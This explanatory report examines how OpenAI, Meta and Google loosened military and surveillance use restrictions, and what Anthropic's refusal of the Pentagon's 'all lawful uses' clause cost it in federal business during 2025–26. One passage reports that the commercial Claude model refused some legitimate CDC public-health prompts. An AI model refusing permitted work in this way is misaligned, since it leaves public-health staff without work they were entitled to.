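# What it costs AI developers to keep use restrictions that their rivals have loosened

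## Use restrictions and how AI companies loosened them

Companies that develop large AI models sell much the same product to schools, hospitals, advertisers and armies, and most publish rules on what customers may do with it. A use restriction is a rule, usually in a contract or published usage policy, that forbids certain uses of the model. Many restrictions, such as bans on fraud or spreading malware, only repeat the criminal law. Others forbid things the law allows at least some customers to do, such as designing a missile or tracking a suspect's movements. These restrictions can be expensive to keep, because a customer with a lawful purpose can buy from a rival that allows it.

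Since 2024, several developers have loosened their restrictions, especially for military and security customers. Some deleted or narrowed a rule, and others granted exceptions. A carve-out is an exception written into a rule for a particular kind of customer or use, such as lawful police work. A holdout is a developer that keeps a restriction after its rivals have loosened theirs. The main example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early 2026 it refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for everything the law permits, and the government responded by barring it from federal business. (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025; "the Pentagon" means the same body.) How much such a refusal costs depends partly on what the restriction can do in practice and partly on how far other developers have already loosened theirs.

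### What makes a restriction bind

A developer can train its model to decline certain requests, run software that screens what users type and blocks or flags apparent misuse, and write the rule into the terms that customers accept. The commercial version of Claude has all three layers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August 27 ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. For ordinary customers, the layers support one another. Under the current version of its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off anyone whom its monitoring staff suspect of a violation. The technical layers affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with the government and outside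 partners to make the model usable for public health staff.

Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers, has screening software that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot intervene. Once the Pentagon or one of its main contractors has the finished model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic cannot quietly update the model either, because any change requires training a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called the usage policy on this work "a purely contractual limit", and the government did not dispute that Anthropic lacks access to deployed models.

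If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift the phone records of millions of Americans, Anthropic could not have detected it. The company would have had to learn of the breach from the customer, a contractor or a newspaper. Like any other supplier, it could then have complained, sued or withheld the next model. A limit like this depends on the customer's willingness to honor its contracts, and it cannot interrupt a military operation.

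Training is the least documented part of the record. A model keeps its trained refusals wherever it runs, and the court found that Claude Gov has some of the commercial protections too, but it did not say how much the training differs. Anthropic trains its general models using a long statement of values that it calls Claude's "constitution". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026), argues that this constitution does not govern the models Anthropic builds for the military, so the constraints in the dispute with the Pentagon were "contractual, not constitutional". The evidence that it does not govern them is slightly weaker than that, because Anthropic had told *Time* magazine only that military models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Still, nobody in the lawsuit pointed to a trained refusal that would have stopped the Pentagon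 from doing what the contract forbade.

### Three companies change their rules

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the first to loosen its restrictions. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy forbade activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The version published that day still banned using the service to harm people, with "develop or use weapons" as an example, but dropped the words "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the change; The Intercept revealed it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 revision only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service.

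OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, would not tell The Intercept whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. OpenAI later explained the change in a statement that Verdict carried. The company said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this work. The concern is fair, since a flat ban covers software repair as well as targeting, but OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive work instead of deleting the general rule. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new text put legality ahead of safety, since much weapons development and military activity is lawful.

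Meta took a different route in November 2024, giving permission to a class of customers. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), its president of global affairs, announced that the company was making its Llama models available to US agencies working on defense and national security and to their suppliers, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. The uses went well beyond administrative work, as one partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weak points. Clegg argued that open models would become a world standard, as Linux had, and that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one. Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. Agencies can run Llama in data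 centers they manage themselves, so any conditions Meta attaches have the same weakness as the limits on Claude Gov.

Google had the most restrictions to withdraw. In 2018 it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The list appeared days after Google confirmed that it would not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. In the same post, Google promised to keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

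Google removed its list of four refusals on February 4, 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced the new principles, the company wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies and like-minded companies should work together to support national security, among other goals. The post did not mention the pledges Google was dropping, which readers learned about from press reports such as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). It kept softer versions of two of the refusals, in which Google says it will respect international law and human rights and check that benefits substantially outweigh risks. It included no equivalent of the bans on weapons and surveillance.

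None of the three companies told the public it was lifting a ban. OpenAI said it was making its policy clearer, Meta said it was making its models available, and Google called its change an update. This wording makes the loosening hard to date from the companies' own pages alone, and suggests they expected some embarrassment.

### Rules on surveillance

Some developers kept restrictions on surveillance, and whether police can use their products depends on small differences in wording. In September 2025 OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Albergotti (2025) pointed out in the Semafor article *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that this wording implies that monitoring with legal authority is acceptable. On this reading, a warrant provides the authorization.

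Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6 of that year, forbade tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications "without their consent", and gave facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. A warrant does not meet this condition, because the person under investigation has not consented. The same section ruled out every official law enforcement application except back-office work and certain kinds of data analysis, chiefly in searches for missing people.

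Anthropic rewrote the section in the late summer of 2025. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company acknowledged that its list of exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which police uses it permitted, and said that the new text changed only the language. The heading, which Gizmodo quoted that September, now referred to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes", which implied that others were permitted. But Albergotti found that the policy did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context, which left Anthropic room to interpret its ban on such surveillance broadly.

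Other developers had fewer rules to interpret. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' public terms as of November 2025. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a section on criminal justice, surveillance and law enforcement, and only they prohibited developing weapons. Google had a single clause on tracking people without consent. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had no such section. The comparison records only whether a category appears, so it counts OpenAI's narrower rule and Anthropic's broader one the same. It also covers only public terms, and a private contract with a government may differ from them.

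OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies have since become more similar. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already required human review of automated high-stakes decisions in national security and law enforcement. The version that took effect on November 20, 2026 also forbids monitoring or profiling people through their private information "without their authorization", which is nearly the same test that Anthropic uses. OpenAI must approve any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use, and it may grant approved partners exceptions within principles that restrict mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's ban now explicitly covers monitoring in police investigations and the analysis of data that someone else collected earlier.

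### Anthropic's own exceptions

Anthropic loosened its rules too, starting before Meta and Google did. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (September 2023) prohibited weapons design, battlefield management and nearly all police work, with no exception for governments. The June 2024 policy kept those prohibitions for the general public but allowed Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailored the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, provided Anthropic judged the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The exception is open-ended, and readers can't tell from the policy what a given agency has obtained.

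Later that year Anthropic began offering Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through a platform that the data analytics company Palantir had built on Amazon's cloud. The advertised tasks were reviewing documents, finding patterns in large amounts of data and helping officials make decisions, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. By January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, the policy for Pentagon work also allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations, which means breaking into an adversary's computers. Anthropic's ordinary terms prohibited other customers from doing this without the owner's permission.

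The Pentagon's version prohibited mass surveillance of Americans throughout, as well as lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and fire on targets without a human making the decision. In the contract talks that began in the fall of 2025, Anthropic agreed to give up most of its other restrictions but held out on these two. Its dispute with the Pentagon was never about whether an AI company should serve the military at all.

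### The buyer sets a condition

Until the winter of 2025–26, use restrictions mattered mostly in competition between developers. Each developer wrote its own policy, and an agency that disliked one could buy from another developer or negotiate an exception. The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), issued on January 9, changed this. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary responsible for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The parties to the later dispute also called this clause "all lawful uses". Defense One (2026) explained that the clause requires a use of AI to meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, and no higher standard because a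 machine is involved.

Hegseth justified the change by the need for speed. He described military AI as a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means making a model reliably follow human intentions). He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. A department on that schedule has reason to prefer one standard clause to negotiating separately with each supplier over what its policy permits.

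The Department of War also had other suppliers. Its press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples of the models on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million personnel. Google had withdrawn its weapons pledge eleven months earlier.

The clause made it more expensive to keep even one restriction. Previously, a developer that banned a single military use could expect to lose only the sales that depended on that use. Under Hegseth's instruction, a developer that refuses to allow mass surveillance of Americans where the law would permit it also cannot sell the Pentagon a model for unrelated work, such as summarizing maintenance manuals.

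## The 2025 refusal of domestic surveillance uses and the criticism it drew

Anthropic's first public dispute with the Trump administration over a use restriction came in September 2025, four months before Hegseth's instruction. Albergotti reported in Semafor that contractors serving federal law enforcement agencies had asked to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic had refused. The company's policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use its models, because all three conduct surveillance.

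Semafor's account comes from two unnamed senior officials, and Anthropic declined to comment. The article doesn't name any contractor or describe any particular request, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic turned down a tool for following one suspect under a warrant or one for sifting data on millions of people. The reasons to refuse the second are much stronger. In Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, an unnamed source confirmed that the usage policy restricted work related to domestic surveillance, and an Anthropic representative pointed out that Claude was available across the intelligence community. Neither discussed the refused requests.

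### The officials' complaints

The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, according to its politics. The timing counts against this, because Anthropic's bans were already in force in June 2024, under the Biden administration, and Anthropic says the 2025 rewording did not change their substance. The officials would have needed to show that Anthropic had approved a comparable request from a customer it liked better, and the article mentions no such request.

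Still, the suspicion is hard to dismiss completely, because Anthropic does grant exceptions at its own discretion. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The announcement does not name the agencies or explain how Anthropic selected them, so a contractor whose request failed could not check whether someone else's had succeeded.

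The officials' complaint about vague wording has more merit, because the policy left "domestic surveillance" undefined. It did, however, list forbidden conduct, and Anthropic published examples. Its help page for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, rules out monitoring people's online activities or movements without notification or consent. But examples like this cover the obvious cases and do not settle whether a detective may ask Claude to summarize call records that the police already hold under a court order.

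The June 2024 exception for data analysis also applied only if the work did not impair anyone's civil liberties, which left Anthropic to decide the hard cases. The current policy is more specific, so contractors can plan around it. Anthropic now forbids using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, or to improve surveillance tools, and it expressly permits legal research by law enforcement agencies. The officials would probably not have liked this policy any better, because it is also strict.

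One official said that Anthropic's position amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. Gizmodo agreed but saw nothing wrong with that. It added that the company also had a legal motive, because agencies have conducted warrantless surveillance before and a supplier that stays out of such work protects itself.

Anthropic gave a fuller answer only later, in its contract talks with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". His argument depends on how much labor surveillance used to require. Even where the law let an agency hold large amounts of information about Americans, the agency lacked the staff to read it all, which gave people some protection that no statute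 provided. A model that can read millions of records removes that protection without any change in the law. Anthropic also had a concern about reliability, separate from the ethics of policing. It believed that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

This is a good argument for restricting mass surveillance but a weaker one for the rule Anthropic was enforcing in September 2025, which on its face also covered tracking a single suspect under a warrant. Courts and legislatures have long dealt with such tracking, and a company that forbids it substitutes its own judgment for theirs. Anthropic seems never to have used the argument that broadly. With the Pentagon, it defended only a ban on mass surveillance, but its public policy still forbids monitoring in ordinary police investigations.

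A private company can usually answer such criticism by saying that it may decline work it dislikes and that the customer may go elsewhere. That answer was less convincing where contractors had no comparable model to turn to, because Anthropic's refusal largely determined what the agency could do with AI.

Albergotti added his own argument that people in government contracting generally frown on suppliers that pick and choose among uses. An agency that has Microsoft Office can use Excel to track weapons or pencils, but it might pay for access to an AI model and only then discover that the supplier prohibits the use it had in mind.

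Software suppliers do place some restrictions on their government users. Anthropic's own terms, as published by the government reseller Carahsoft, forbid customers to reverse engineer the service or use it to build a competing product. But these clauses protect the supplier's business without limiting the agency's mission, so they do not really meet the objection. A better reply is that an officer decides which names go into a spreadsheet, whereas a model can propose the names itself, and it can be wrong. The court accepted as undisputed that language models can reproduce mistaken judgments from their training data, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, stated that the company had never tested Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

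On this view, the restriction resembles a manufacturer's warning about an untested use. An agency could run the tests itself and accept the risk, as it might with other equipment. The reliability argument therefore supports a restriction only until someone does the testing, while the argument that the law is outdated supports it until legislators act.

### The autumn quarrel with David Sacks

Criticism of Anthropic grew louder in October. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as the White House's "AI and crypto czar", wrote on X on October 14 that the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means shaping rules to benefit oneself at the expense of smaller competitors. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he believed was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running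 a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, which described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that people should admit to fearing. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

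The attack came a month after the Semafor article, but Sacks gave a reason other than the surveillance dispute. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him as saying that "the real issue" was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". Anthropic had opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, and had then supported California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Albergotti's September article listed the fight over state laws as an earlier clash with the administration, so part of the hostility predated the report of the surveillance refusals.

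Anthropic defended itself on the same ground. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that the company preferred a single federal standard but could not wait for Congress, and that the Senate had rejected the ten-year moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Amodei did not mention domestic surveillance in the statement. His example of revenue that Anthropic had given up was its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control.

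SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, which would be odd if the company aimed to burden startups. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed their warnings and that the two sides disagreed about the nature of the technology. Sincere people can still profit from the rules they propose, and 404 Media noted that many critics of the AI industry would agree with Sacks that talk of dangerous AI makes the companies building it seem more valuable.

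The disputes over surveillance and state laws overlap because the officials who spoke to Semafor and the White House's AI advisers both suspected a political motive. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, argued that the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and resented its loss of influence (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025). Sacks wrote that Anthropic had positioned itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025). Officials who already saw the company this way had a reason to read an old rule about police work as a partisan act. It is impossible to measure how much of the ill will came from the surveillance refusals, but Sacks's posts suggest that state regulation accounted for more of it, at least in public.

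### What the refusal cost in 2025

The most direct cost was the business Anthropic turned away. Nobody has published the value of that business, but it must have been small compared with the company's other sales. Amodei reported in October that Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

Beyond that, Anthropic is not known to have lost a federal contract over the refusals. In August 2025 GSA (2025), the agency that arranges purchasing for much of the government, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches for a nominal $1. The agreement lasted through the autumn, and GSA ended it only after President Trump ordered agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using Claude, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Anthropic also kept its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200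 million, and its place on classified networks. When Sacks denied that he was targeting the company, he pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use.

Anthropic also kept its access to Congress. Its head of national security testified before a Senate subcommittee on December 2 (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Perhaps the strongest evidence is that the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of both ICE and the Secret Service, was still deploying or testing Claude in February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*. This doesn't rule out less visible losses, since an agency that chose a rival for a new project that autumn would have had no reason to announce why.

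Anthropic probably lost little by refusing mainly because some customers had no alternative. The officials told Semafor that in some cases the Claude models on Amazon's government cloud were the only top-tier models cleared for top secret work. Competitors could not quickly offer a replacement. The court found that Anthropic's own clearance to support classified projects had taken 18 months of vetting. A model also needs a cloud service with its own security approvals, and Anthropic had a head start through Amazon, one of its investors. Removing Claude to punish the company would have left some contractors with a weaker model or none, so officials who resented its policy had a practical reason to tolerate it.

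This protection applied only to classified work. A contractor building an unclassified tool for the police could instead use models from OpenAI, whose policy appeared to allow monitoring with legal authority. The protection would also last only until a rival obtained clearance. Albergotti thought the quality of Anthropic's models protected it too, but warned that its politics could eventually hurt its government business.

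Five months later, in the last week of February 2026, Elon Musk's xAI received certification to work with classified military systems. On February 27, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. That same day, Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude. The timing fits the idea that the government had held back because it lacked substitutes for Claude, although by then the Pentagon and Anthropic were also in an open dispute over the "all lawful uses" term.

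## How refusing "all lawful uses" cost Anthropic its federal business

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in the fall of 2025, during talks about a larger sale that would put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department-wide platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to drop every use restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

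Anthropic's offer would have let the Pentagon use Claude for nearly anything lawful except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though the court does not list the restrictions the company agreed to drop.

### The talks and the ultimatum

From December 4, 2025, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could have grave consequences. In January he wrote that Anthropic had based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. The reliability argument would no longer apply if the models improved enough. But Anthropic also held that giving up the two limits would betray its founders' purpose in starting the company,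 so better test results might not have settled the matter. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Michael's main grievance came from a December 4 meeting. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department could call them for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations, which is a little unfair because the call would have relaxed an existing ban. Still, his alarm was understandable, because an officer under attack can't wait for an executive in San Francisco to answer the phone, and nobody elected or appointed that executive to make the decision.

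Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The court found nothing in the record showing what worried the executive, and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use. Amodei had told the department before their relationship broke down that the company did not object to the use.

By January both sides were also arguing in public. Hegseth said the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against democracies' abuse of AI, and returned to the subject in a *New York Times* interview on February 12.

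Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the department had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

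Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one of two actions if it did not comply by the deadline. The department might bar Anthropic from working with other agencies or anyone affiliated with the department, and designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

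The threats were consistent as bargaining tactics, since either would have freed the Pentagon from a supplier's conditions. But they relied on contradictory claims about Claude, because the first required a finding that the company was a danger to military systems and the second required a finding that the military could not do without it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

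At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

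The negotiators kept working even after Hegseth formally signed the designation. The next day, March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The remaining disagreement over wording may therefore have been small, and the penalty bore little relation to its size. The district court concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for airing the dispute in public. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the retaliation claim in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Whichever court is right, Anthropic would probably not have faced an ultimatum if it had accepted the clause in the fall.

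### From one department to the whole government

Nobody in the lawsuit disputed the Pentagon's right to stop buying from Anthropic if it disliked the company's terms. But Anthropic lost far more than one customer, because Trump's order also covered agencies that had no objection to the two restrictions. For example, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

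Agencies acted on the order quickly, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On a Friday evening, GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, its shared platform for AI tools, which cut off other agencies that reached Claude through it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove the company as a subcontractor too. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would disable its version of Claude, and on Monday told employees to identify what depended on it and what might replace it.

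The order also stopped new business. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security used firewalls to block its staff from using Claude.

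Veterans Affairs, Commerce, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission also withdrew some or all access. Counting the Pentagon, at least 14 departments and agencies had acted by early March. The court found that officials had ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products at nine of them, including State, Treasury, Energy and GSA, but it found too little evidence of a final decision at the other five, including HHS. The agencies mostly cited the president's order as their reason, not anything Claude had done or refused to do.

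The ban lasted less than a month for the civilian agencies. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin suspended it with a preliminary injunction that left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. The government later argued that Anthropic had not suffered much, because agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. Lin replied that the injunction had prevented the terminations.

### How much money was at stake

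The best-known figure is for the Pentagon agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million over two years. That was the most the department could spend, not necessarily what it had spent or would have spent. Spread evenly, it comes to $100 million a year, or about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October 2025. About seven months of the agreement had passed before the break, so Anthropic could have lost only what remained.

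The GSA agreement was worth even less in cash. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user, and GSA counts about 3.5 million federal employees as potential users of its discounted AI tools. If all of them had signed up at that price, Anthropic would have collected about $3.5 million. The company also stood to lose the chance to turn people who had learned to use Claude at a discount into full-price customers.

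Expected revenue is a better measure of the damage. Before the break, Anthropic forecast more than $500 million in recurring public-sector revenue (the yearly value of continuing subscriptions and contracts) for 2026. Afterward it forecast about $350 million, a drop of at least $150 million, or roughly 30 percent. Anthropic had an interest in stressing its losses, and the public sector includes more than federal agencies. But Anthropic still expected to keep most of this business despite an order for every federal agency to stop using its products.

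Neither the ceiling nor the forecasts record money received. Anthropic's real loss is the difference between what agencies would have paid it in 2026 without the dispute and what they did pay. Nobody can observe the first amount, so the forecast is the closest substitute. It probably leaves out some of what Anthropic might have earned later from a GenAI.mil deployment, which could have introduced Claude to a large part of the military.

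Anthropic also told the court it feared that full enforcement of the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its whole public-sector forecast was only about half a billion dollars, so most of that loss would have had to come from private customers.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

Hegseth told Amodei that he had other suppliers, but xAI and OpenAI were only just gaining access to classified networks. They could replace Claude within the coming year, but not immediately. That was enough to make the threat believable, since Anthropic could no longer assume that the Pentagon would have to come back. Because the department still needed Claude in the meantime, Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep serving it for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help.

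On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. Three weeks later the injunction suspended the designation behind this instruction, but the department continued to replace Anthropic's products. In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). That month the Pentagon said it had moved two-thirds of its AI workflows.

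Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence, had moved months earlier. Michael expected to move the rest by the end of September. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, because one refers to AI workflows and the other to classified systems. Neither measures how much revenue went with the work.

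The Pentagon finished removing Anthropic's products roughly a month late. The Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of October 5 that the department had stopped using them, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. About a week later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, confirmed that the Pentagon had replaced Claude and said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

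Unclassified work also took time. The department advertised Grok in January, but Grok and ChatGPT did not join Gemini on GenAI.mil until August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

It is hard to tell whether the replacements are as good as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But he had negotiated against Anthropic and had written the memo that justified its designation, and Sankar's company supplies Maven. An unnamed official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This doesn't settle the question either, because the official mainly blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build AI agents or connect the model to an email inbox.

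Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because the leading developer changes so often. If he is right, Anthropic would soon have had to share the classified market with OpenAI, Google and xAI anyway, so by refusing it lost a share of that market rather than the near-monopoly it had in 2025.

### Mythos and the agencies that kept buying

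The strength of the government's threat to stop using Anthropic depended on how good the alternatives were, and in April 2026 Anthropic released a model that agencies wanted to use. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, a program that offered the new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

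Around the same time, the White House budget office began preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which had declared Anthropic a security risk about six weeks earlier.

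In June, agencies eager for Mythos had heard nothing from the White House about how they could use it, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. Around then, CISA, the government's civilian cyberdefense agency, got full access to a preview version but still had no clear instructions, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

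Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the next version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 and another new model after a several-week dispute (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

Mythos probably helped Anthropic's bargaining position more than its income. The company committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers, so an agency's use of the model did not necessarily bring in money.

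Paying federal customers also returned. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through the reseller Carahsoft in May and July, according to *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026). The Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" Claude, months after the department's nuclear weapons agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

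Administration officials gave conflicting accounts of Anthropic's standing. On September 2 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". Michael posted the next day that the company was still a designated supply chain risk. Both statements were defensible, since Lin had struck down one designation on August 27 while a second, under a different law, remained in force. But an agency official deciding whether to buy Claude that week would have had trouble knowing which statement to follow. The appeals court upheld the second designation on September 25.

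GSA had cut off Claude within hours in February, but on October 27 it signed a larger agreement with Anthropic. The new agreement replaced the $1 offer with a 40 percent discount on what agencies use, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). By then, HHS had given Anthropic a sole-source contract (one awarded without competing bids).

At the end of 2026, Anthropic was out of the Pentagon's classified systems but selling to much of the civilian government. Anthropic reports in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that its users include about 500 federal, state and local organizations, that use across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year, and that Claude for Government has about eight times as many weekly users as in February. It gives no starting figure for either growth rate, and much of the growth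 took place while agencies could get Claude for $1 per user. The figures are good evidence that the ban did not keep civilian agencies away for long, but weak evidence about revenue.

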